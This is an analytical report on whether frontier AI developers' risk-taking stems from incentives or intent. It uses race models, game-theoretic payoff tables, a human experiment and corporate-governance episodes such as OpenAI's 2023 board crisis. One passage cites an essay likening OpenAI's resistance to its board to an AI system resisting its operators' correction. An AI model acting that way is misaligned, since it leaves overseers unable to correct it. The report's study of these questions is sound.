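# Incentives or Intent: How Researchers Explain the Conduct of AI Developers

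## The question and the terms it needs

Several companies are building AI systems that their own leaders and researchers say could kill everyone. People who study these companies, report on them or work for them disagree about why the companies keep building these systems, and why they do it so fast. Some point to pressures that would act on any company in the same position, such as those from rivals and investors. Others point to what the particular people in charge want, know or hide.

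Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer most concerned with safety. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them.

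Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to do the most good. Many of them concluded early that advanced AI might end human life, and EA donors have paid for much of the research on preventing that. The AI safety community is the wider group of researchers, in companies, universities and non-profits, who work on the problem. The two groups overlap, and members of both have gone to work at frontier developers. Arguments about developers' motives are touchy in both groups, partly because the people under discussion are often friends or former colleagues.

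The question reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Two serving Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of it, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. TechSpot (2026) noted that he rated the risk from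 current models as low. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Both figures are personal guesses, and Amodei's refers to a vaguer outcome than extinction.

Observers drew opposite lessons from the same posts. Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic employee, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rejected the charge of hypocrisy and described a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone. Others saw the posts as advertising, because Anthropic was weeks away from a planned share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that warning of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars strikes critics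 as hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, that the marketing theory is "demonstrably false" because the worry is decades old and predates OpenAI and Anthropic. He allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. The age of the worry shows that no company invented it as a sales pitch, but it doesn't settle how a given company uses it now.

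### Two kinds of explanation

An incentive-based explanation attributes conduct to the rewards and penalties of a position, which would influence most people who held it. An intent-based explanation attributes it to particular people's aims, or to what they know or conceal.

Marks gave an incentive-based explanation. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another. It describes a worried engineer who thinks that disaster is likely but that one person's resignation would barely change the odds, and whose job brings a six- or seven-figure salary and the respect of important people. The page also warns that simple game-theoretic stories like this often get real psychology wrong.

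Coxon explained the two companies differently. At OpenAI, he wrote, many "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". That is an intent-based explanation because it concerns what the staff have taken in, although Coxon accuses nobody of malice. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understand the stakes but are "locked in a race" and believe that nobody else will act responsibly. This explanation combines a pressure with a belief held by particular people. Other founders might have felt the same pressure and concluded that they should stay out.

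Intent-based explanations therefore cover much innocent and even admirable conduct. Bad intent is a narrower category, which means aiming at harm or personal gain against one's stated purpose, or knowingly deceiving others about that purpose.

An example illustrates the difference between incentive-based and intent-based explanations. Northgate, an imaginary frontier developer, tests each new model for dangerous abilities for six weeks before release. After a rival launches a stronger model, Northgate cuts the tests on its own next model to one week and releases it. On the incentive-based reading, Northgate was about to lose customers and was under pressure from investors, and almost any management would have done the same. On the intent-based reading, the chief executive had considered the tests a nuisance for a year and used the rival's launch as an opportunity to cut them.

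### Why any firm, and why this firm

The two readings of Northgate may answer different questions, even though they look like competitors. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel built a theory of explanation on this possibility in *Forms of Explanation* (1981). On his account, explaining something means saying why it happened rather than one of a set of alternatives, and changing the alternatives changes the right answer. His best-known illustration is an anecdote about the bank robber Willie Sutton, which Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 7* (2017) retells while noting that it is apocryphal. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton says it's because that's where the money is. The priest wanted to know why he robbed instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of corner shops.

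Garfinkel's other example, which Haslanger (2015) discusses at length in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, bears more directly on companies. A teacher decides in advance to give a class of fifty exactly one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes a thoughtful and original exam and gets the A. The quality of her exam is a poor explanation of her grade, because five other students could have written thoughtful and original exams too, and only one of the six could have received the A. Mary got it because her exam was the best, but nothing about her explains why there was only one A. If each grade were independent, there would be 3<sup>50</sup> possible sets of grades for the class. The curve rules out all but a tiny fraction of these, and a good explanation has to take that limit into account.

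Haslanger generalises from grades to social positions. She separates a position in a structure, which she calls a node, from the person who occupies it. In her main example, Lisa and Larry, who are equally talented and free of prejudice about sex roles, have a baby and cannot afford childcare. Women where they live earn on average 75 percent of what men earn, so it makes sense for Lisa to give up work. Her decision could be explained by her wish to do what is best for the family. But a woman with a quite different character would probably do the same in Lisa's position, and the explanation by position covers them both. It is also more stable, because it still holds when the details of anyone's psychology change.

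Haslanger also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A triggering cause explains why something happened at that moment, and a structuring cause explains why the trigger produced that result rather than another. At Northgate, the trigger was a decision the chief executive made in the week of the rival's launch. The structuring causes explain why a rival's launch leads to less testing rather than a price cut or a press release. Perhaps the company that ships first earns more, and no law sets a minimum testing period. Race models, which are mathematical accounts of teams trading safety for speed, deal with structuring causes.

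"Why did Northgate cut its tests?" can mean at least two things. One is "why do firms in Northgate's position cut tests when they could keep them?", which can be answered in terms of incentives. Another is "why did Northgate cut its tests when another developer, facing the same launch, kept all six weeks?" Since both firms felt the same pressure, the answer must be some difference between them, which may lie in their people, cash reserves or boards. Which question matters depends on what one means to do about the conduct, a point Haslanger (2018) makes about structure in general in *Social explanation*. A legislature will care more about the first question, and a board deciding whether to dismiss the chief executive will care more about the second.

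This division of labour can hide real conflicts between the two kinds of explanation, because almost any explanation is safe if its defenders may choose the question. For example, "nearly anyone in that position would have cut the tests" and "a more careful chief executive would have kept them" are claims about the same contrast, and they cannot both be true.

A position can settle conduct to a greater or lesser degree, and Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, gives a way to think about this. Ross drops Haslanger's idea that structures explain in the way wholes explain their parts because, she argues, everyone is part of many wholes that explain nothing about them. She treats structure and individual choice as interacting causes, with structure constraining choice. In one of her cases, taken from Haslanger, Jason is a poor man whose factory shift starts at six in the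 morning. The city cancels the only bus that would get him there, and he loses his job. The cancelled route explains the loss because it left him no way to get to work. If the bus had run and Jason had stayed in bed, his choice would explain the loss.

Frontier developers are not in Jason's situation. Northgate could have waited five more weeks and lost some customers. Whether "we had no choice" is true depends on a factual question, which is whether that loss would have been an annoyance or the end of the company. And unlike Jason, who did not cancel the bus, the founders of AI companies chose to enter the race, which added to the pressure on everyone else in it.

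### Grades of intent

When people do turn to the occupant, "intent" is too imprecise a word. American criminal law had a similar problem with terms such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures that the American Law Institute published in 1962, replaced them with four mental states, ranked from most to least blameworthy. This report uses them only as vocabulary and does not suggest that anyone has committed a crime.

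| Mental state | Definition in the Code, in brief | At Northgate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's conscious object | The chief executive announces "full testing" in order to make customers believe in six weeks of it |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Engineers show him a fault that is sure to help criminals break into computers, and he releases the model for the revenue |
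| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Engineers tell him there is a one-in-ten chance that the missing five weeks would have caught something serious, and he goes ahead |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | He never asks what the other five weeks were for |

The Code applies these states to each element of an offence separately, which is worth doing here because one person can be reckless about a disaster and purposeful about misleading the public. Bad intent, as defined above, covers the deceptive announcement. It also covers the release of the faulty model if the aim was private revenue and the stated purpose was safety. The reckless and negligent versions may involve no bad intent and still deserve severe blame.

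Very few people accuse a real developer of wanting a catastrophe, and an estimate of 10 or 25 percent is far from practical certainty. The serious accusation about the harm itself is therefore recklessness, and most of the argument is about whether the risk is "unjustifiable". Under the Code's test, that depends partly on the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the person. A developer who says that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first admits the risk and claims a justification for it. Whether or not the claim is right, it makes the incentives part of the case about intent, because the same conduct is less blameworthy if the race is as tight as the developer believes.

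Motivated reasoning fits badly into this scheme. It means reaching a belief because it is convenient, while experiencing it as an honest conclusion. Suppose that Northgate's chief executive reads the old test reports after the rival's launch and becomes sincerely convinced that the first week always caught everything important. Under the Code, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". His sincere belief therefore rules out knowledge. It also rules out recklessness, since nobody can consciously disregard a risk they do not think is there. That leaves negligence, the mildest of the four, which seems the wrong description of someone who studied the evidence hard and distorted it. It is also awkward that the scheme treats people as less culpable when they are better at convincing themselves. If he had instead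 avoided the reports because he suspected what was in them, he would be more culpable under the scheme. The two cases can look identical from outside, and writers on unconscious motives dispute whether the sincere version should count as bad intent.

### Mistake theory and conflict theory

People often decide between these readings before they have much evidence, and their defaults can be described as mistake theory and conflict theory. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander popularised the terms in a January 2018 Slate Star Codex essay, *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, crediting a commenter on the blog with the distinction. Mistake theorists treat politics as medicine, in which the state is ill, everyone wants it to recover, and the doctors disagree about the diagnosis. They value debate and follow Hanlon's razor, the maxim that one should not attribute to malice what stupidity explains better. Conflict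 theorists treat politics as war between blocs with opposed interests. To them, debating the powerful is like debating one's boss about a raise, where power settles the outcome and a boss who appeals to fine principles is probably making a poor offer. The easy version of mistake theory blames problems on fools, and the hard version on the difficulty of the questions. The easy version of conflict theory blames villains, and the hard version blames clashes between comprehensible values.

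Alexander thought conflict theory was "probably" less helpful than mistake theory, but admitted he had not taken it seriously enough. Ngo's *In defence of conflict theory* (2018) disputes this judgment of its helpfulness. Effective altruists still use the terms, and the EA Forum's *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory* entry describes the contrast as one between a problem to solve and a war to win.

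The distinction between incentives and intent does not neatly match Alexander's distinction between mistake theory and conflict theory, because incentives also figure in conflict theory. One reader, quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), pointed out that people with misaligned incentives want different things, which is what conflict theory is supposed to be about. Alexander accepted the criticism and said that he had drawn both theories as caricatures. In a post carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018), he took up the related challenge that Marxism began with a "dry incentive-based explanation" of what capitalists do. He went on to defend a difference in how the two sides respond to conflict, with mistake theorists looking for rules that let people get around it and conflict theorists trying to win it.

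In the Northgate case, both mistake theorists and conflict theorists can accept either the incentive-based or the intent-based reading. A mistake theorist who accepts the incentive-based reading sees managers caught in a bad arrangement and proposes a common testing period that every developer might welcome. A conflict theorist can accept all the same facts and add that Northgate's shareholders profit from the five saved weeks while the public carries the risk, so the company will fight the rule unless someone forces it to comply. On the intent-based reading, a mistake theorist supposes that the chief executive misjudged what one week of tests can find and brings him the data, while a conflict theorist supposes that he has already seen the data and asks who has the power to remove him.

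## How a race pushes careful developers to take risks

Economists and philosophers build race models to explain how a developer that fears a disaster can still cut its safety tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, set out the model that later papers on AI races still use as a reference point.

Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because no other team finishes.

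A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while one with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster. No team wants a disaster or profits from one. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

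### Why a leader cuts corners

Suppose there are two teams, Northgate and one rival, and both know that Northgate is ahead in capability by an amount D. Northgate chooses a safety level s. The rival can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − D, since it has to give up enough precaution to make up the lead. Its payoff from doing so is at best s − D, its chance of winning without a disaster. If it stays behind, Northgate wins and the rival's payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore gains the rival nothing when

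s − D ≤ (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. Northgate wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the case in which every team knows the others' capabilities.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, Northgate can stay ahead only if it keeps its safety level at 0.25 or lower, which leaves at least a 75 percent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the rival could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to the rival, while letting Northgate win would be worth 0.1. When Northgate chooses 0.25, both options are worth 0.05 to the rival, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

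| Northgate's lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Northgate's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The lead is part of the structure and would be the same whoever ran the two companies, but enmity, or how much each would mind losing to the other, is a motive. With the same lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 0.8 to 0.25 cuts the chance of disaster from 75 to 20 percent. At zero enmity, even a tiny lead removes the danger entirely. The model therefore includes an assumption about what the racers want, even though people often cite races as the standard incentive-based explanation. Developers who blame the race for the risks they take haven't fully explained their conduct until they say how much they would mind losing, and why. One executive may mind because the rival answers to a dictatorship,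 and another because the rival would get the money and the credit. If they mind equally, the formula gives the same result for both, although most people would judge them differently.

Developers usually say, as Samuel Marks did of Anthropic, that a less responsible competitor would otherwise get there first. This is a fear that the rival's victory would be unsafe, whereas enmity measures only how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. The model can account for this fear with one change, which is to fix the rival's safety level whatever anyone else does. Suppose that level is 0.3, and that Northgate has no enmity and leads by 0.2. Northgate now wins only if its own safety stays below 0.5. If it chooses total safety, the rival wins and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If it settles for just under 0.5, it wins and the chance is about 50 percent, so even a completely unselfish developer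 would cut corners.

The argument from irresponsible rivals has a limit, though. Northgate would never go below the rival's 0.3, because a win below that level would be more dangerous than a loss. If Northgate were behind, it could win only by being more careless than the rival it feared, so it would do best not to compete. The argument works for a developer that is both ahead and safer, and every developer has an interest in believing it is both.

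### More rivals and more information

The danger usually grows with the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is small, skill matters little compared with willingness to take risks, and as µ approaches zero the teams take no precautions. With µ at 1, enmity at 0.5 and all capabilities public, their formulas give a 42 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 67 percent for five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that has a similar result. When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, more of the pool goes into speed.

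Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capability also raises the danger. If two teams each have an enmity of 0.5 and neither knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose total safety. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 56 percent. A team that knows it is weak can see that it will lose the race if it is cautious, and a leader that knows a rival is close can see that taking precautions would lose it the lead.

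This result depends on each team choosing its safety level once, but real developers change course every few months while watching each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from a full pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. Once the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it grows more likely as the gap widens. In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its progress can build a large lead before its rival responds. This model seems the better guide for companies that can react to each other.

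Even firms that care only about profit don't always race in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, but when the risk is high, the firms hold back to let safety catch up. In between, both patterns are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Firms that also cared about harm to the public would find restraint easier to sustain. Ord is more optimistic, arguing in the unpublished note *AI races* that companies are unlikely to race to very low levels of safety, because they would all prefer some other arrangement, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out.

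Careless habits can spread even if teams don't calculate any of this. In the model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. Safe work costs money and is slower, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large enough, caution spreads when constant carelessness carries more than about a 78 percent chance of disaster. Below about 33 percent, carelessness spreads and the developers as a group are better off for it. Between those figures, carelessness still spreads, although the developers would all do better if everyone were careful.

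In this model, "better off" refers only to the developers. A disaster destroys the gains of the company that took the risk and harms nobody else, so a 30 percent risk can count as good for the group. Han and colleagues also let safe developers give up some of their own speed to punish unsafe developers by slowing them down, or to reward other safe ones by speeding them up. Punishment can make developers act safely in the middle range of risk, but where the risk is low it can hold back development that would benefit the group, a problem that rewards avoid.

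### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to represent a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end received 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

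Unsafe choices built up a private risk that the winner would lose all earnings from the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent cap had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings. The loser of the race faced no such risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held up. In the main analysis, which covers 338 participants from the second round onwards, people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both caps. They chose it 64 percent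 of the time under the 10 percent cap, which the researchers added after seeing early results.

The payoffs may explain why the higher cap made so little difference. If both players choose Safe in every round of a nine-round race, the average length, they tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect to earn about 103 units under the 60 percent cap and 99 under the 90 percent cap, so a small edge is very tempting under both. But if both players choose Unsafe in every round under the 90 percent cap, each can expect to earn fewer than 7 units.

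Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that participants' odds of playing Unsafe roughly doubled when their opponent had just played it. In the form of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, this association narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, falling behind predicted playing Unsafe next, with p = 0.048 in one version of the full analysis and p = 0.113 in another. Among people who had just played Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

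The experiment gives modest support to the incentive explanation, because the rival's behaviour predicted participants' choices and their personal appetite for risk did not. However, participants who opened with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later, which suggests a difference between individuals that the gambles did not detect. The experiment also had no comparison group working alone, so it cannot show that competition itself made anyone less careful.

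The game is also a poor guide to a shared catastrophe, because a trailing player lost nothing through the winner's recklessness. If one company's AI could kill everyone, its rivals would be in danger too. People might then hold back more, because a reckless race would endanger them, or less, because their own caution would no longer protect them. The game also had no bystanders, and people who gamble with £2 of their own may treat other people's lives differently. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the race with AI language models, which followed more extreme policies than people did, but it keeps the rule that a player's risk-taking endangers only that player.

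A developer's private risk matches the risk to society more closely when accidents are smaller. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects developers to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" because they fear a public and regulatory backlash. A company with that fear has a selfish reason to guard against accidents it would survive.

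### Whether anyone should race towards a disaster

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) doubts that developers who fear a catastrophe are in an arms race. She starts with an ordinary arms race between two players, in which building weapons costs one unit and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. Building is always the better choice. She then changes the rules so that if anyone builds, everyone loses ten units. Now neither player should build, whatever the other does. Likewise, someone who expects near-certain death from powerful AI has no reason to build it first.

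Few people are that pessimistic, as Grace acknowledges, so she adds a game in which building brings a 50 percent chance of doom and otherwise leads back to the ordinary arms race. If Northgate were one of the players, its expected payoffs would be these:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate builds | −6 | −1 |
| Northgate holds back | −10 | 0 |

In this case, Northgate should do whatever its rival does. With the same payoffs but a chance of doom below 45 percent, Northgate should build regardless of what its rival does. Between 45 and 90 percent it should copy the rival, and above 90 percent it should never build.

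Under Grace's payoffs, Dario Amodei's 25 percent and Evan Hubinger's "above 10 percent" both seem to fall in the range where racing is rational. But Grace invented those payoffs to illustrate a point, and they make losing to a rival exactly as bad as extinction, which Armstrong and colleagues would call an enmity of 1. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, enmity falls to about 0.18. Then, if its rival holds back, Northgate should build only if the chance of doom is below about 8 percent. At 10 or 25 percent, both companies would do best to hold back if each could count on the other to do the same.

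The proviso matters because, if the rival is already building, a greater loss from extinction doesn't change Northgate's choice. Northgate faces the same chance of the same catastrophe whether or not it joins in, so the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison and only the prize remains. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops this "cancellation effect" in a much more elaborate model and concludes that even an unlimited loss would not stop a race already under way. Tan contrasts this with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players are still deciding whether to start a race, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

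Tan's result holds only if one company's restraint leaves the danger unchanged. Suppose instead that a second builder raises the chance of doom from 50 to 55 percent, and that extinction counts as a loss of 100 units. Northgate can expect to lose 56 units if it joins and 55 if it stays out, so it should stay out even while its rival builds. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because Bob might sprint less carefully, but each additional sprinter makes the ice more likely to break. Whether a worried developer should join therefore depends largely on how much danger its own work adds. A company far behind the leaders may add little, but a leading company's choices affect the danger because others try to match its pace.

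Grace's friends tell her that even a small chance of survival is worth racing for if the rival will build the AI anyway and one's own side would use the victory better. They say foreign winners might be more foolish, or might permanently fix badly thought-out values in place. Grace answers that safety research helps whoever wins, and she tested this with a spreadsheet. In one of her examples, the rival spends nothing on safety, and full caution would reduce one's own chance of coming first from 50 percent to zero. Full caution is still the best choice because half of one's safety work also protects the rival's AI. A company that kept its safety research secret would lose most of the benefit in this example. Grace warns that these models "probably aren't very good" and that their results depend heavily on the assumptions.

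Grace also points to valuable technologies that governments and scientists have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning and, for decades, trials of a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills half a million people a year. She infers that economic pressure on technology is weaker than people suppose. The comparison is imperfect because no one expected cloning or a vaccine to give its first owner lasting power over everyone else.

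Some people believe that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, will give its owner a decisive and lasting advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies this belief as a crucial assumption in the case for racing to build AGI. Coming second is a calamity if the belief is true, but much less frightening if it isn't. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a similar distinction about nuclear weapons. The Second World War would have ended differently if Nazi Germany had built the bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second or third made as much difference during the Cold War. What a comparison between AI and the bomb implies therefore depends on which of these situations is meant.

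### How talk of a race can help to create one

The size of the lead and the strength of the rivalry are partly matters of belief, and people can change beliefs by talking. If Northgate has an enmity of 0.25 and a lead of 0.2 but wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.05, it will reduce its safety level from 0.8 to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 80 percent.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were early in treating the story of a race as a danger separate from the race itself. They warned that the dangers include cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of international conflict, and they sought ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They also accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's stated ambition to lead the world in AI. Han and colleagues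 similarly write that people who believe in a race, "whether real or not", may feel obliged to cut corners.

Most of the later argument concerns the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces how American companies have used the Chinese threat since 2017 to seek contracts and resist regulation. According to the article, China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that does aim to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

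The article also repeats a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", but this judgment of Altman's motive doesn't establish what he believed at the time. Transformer acknowledges that some people who promote the story are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic, whose chief executive it describes as one of the people spreading the story.

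Talk of a race may have effects whatever its motives. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how politicians and companies use the contest with China to argue that the United States can't risk regulating AI developers. Chinese officials hear these arguments too. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that the Trump administration's plan for winning "global dominance" in AI had made things very hard for people in China who want safety rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to start once the story of a race is widely believed. The editors of an anthology from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) think that the story's accuracy matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling.

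It is harder to show that talk of a race with China caused any particular decision to go faster, because the same companies would be competing for customers and researchers if nobody had mentioned China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the race between the United States and China as largely a fiction, but the one among mostly American companies as real. If that is right, the threat from China does not explain well why OpenAI and Anthropic hurry, although it may help explain why the US government lets them.

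Public statements can also encourage restraint. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and restraint are both stable, such statements could help if they led each company to expect restraint from the others. But a developer that intended to keep racing would also have good reason to make such a statement, because its rivals might slow down if they believed it.

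## How investors, market selection and office routine shape conduct

Race models treat each developer as a single decision-maker that picks a safety level. A real developer depends on outsiders for money and chips, its leaders won their jobs over other people, and most of its staff follow procedures that somebody else wrote. Any of these facts can push a company towards risk, but some excuse its leaders more than others.

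### What the need for capital rules out

Training the most capable models takes so much computing power that independent developers have had to raise enormous sums. Anthropic's first public sale of shares, in November 2026, raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's pre-sale prospectus, estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. The company had $131 billion in hand and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue.

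Contracts on this scale limit what leaders can refuse. A company that has promised to pay for chips on the assumption that its sales will multiply can't easily hold back a new model for a year, even if no investor demands a release, because it still has to make the payments. But leaders who later say they had no choice helped to create this constraint by signing the contracts. How tight it is depends on when the payments fall due and whether the company could resell capacity it didn't need. Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026, which gives it more freedom than a start-up that depends on its next funding round.

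Investors also stand to lose far less from a catastrophe than everyone else. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and releasing a model would add $100 billion to its value. The release also carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company and do $20 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, so on average they gain about $89 billion from the release, while the rest of the world loses $200 billion. Insurance could correct this by charging the company for the risk. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

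*Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* describes the gap between commercial goals and human welfare as an alignment problem. A Google DeepMind employee objected that much of the same criticism would also apply to individual safety researchers. The author agreed, but replied that a slightly wrong goal does more damage when a rich and powerful organisation pursues it.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, described part of this pressure a year before the company released Claude. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a model's overall performance improves predictably as developers add data and computing power, which makes a larger model a fairly safe investment. But nobody can predict which particular abilities the larger model will have, and some may be harmful. They listed money and prestige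 among the motives for building such models anyway. The paper supports the incentive-based explanation, but it also makes it harder for Anthropic to plead ignorance. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, people who give in to a pressure they have described in print look more reckless than negligent.

### What the corporate forms were meant to prevent

OpenAI's founders tried to keep investors from controlling the company. When they opened it to outside investors in 2019, they put a profit-making subsidiary under the non-profit's board and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. The board's duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity, so it could in principle stop a profitable release or dismiss a chief executive who put profit first.

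In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's main investor and supplier of computing power, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board's second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, had said two months earlier that AI development should slow to a fifth of its pace or less. He held the post for about three days. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* compares OpenAI's conduct to that of an AI system that resists its operators' attempts to correct it.

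The episode is good evidence about who held power at OpenAI, because the board's formal authority had little effect once the staff and Microsoft, the main supplier, were ready to leave. It is weaker evidence about what investors wanted to do with their power, because the directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour, and nobody has shown that Microsoft or the staff were defending a particular risky release.

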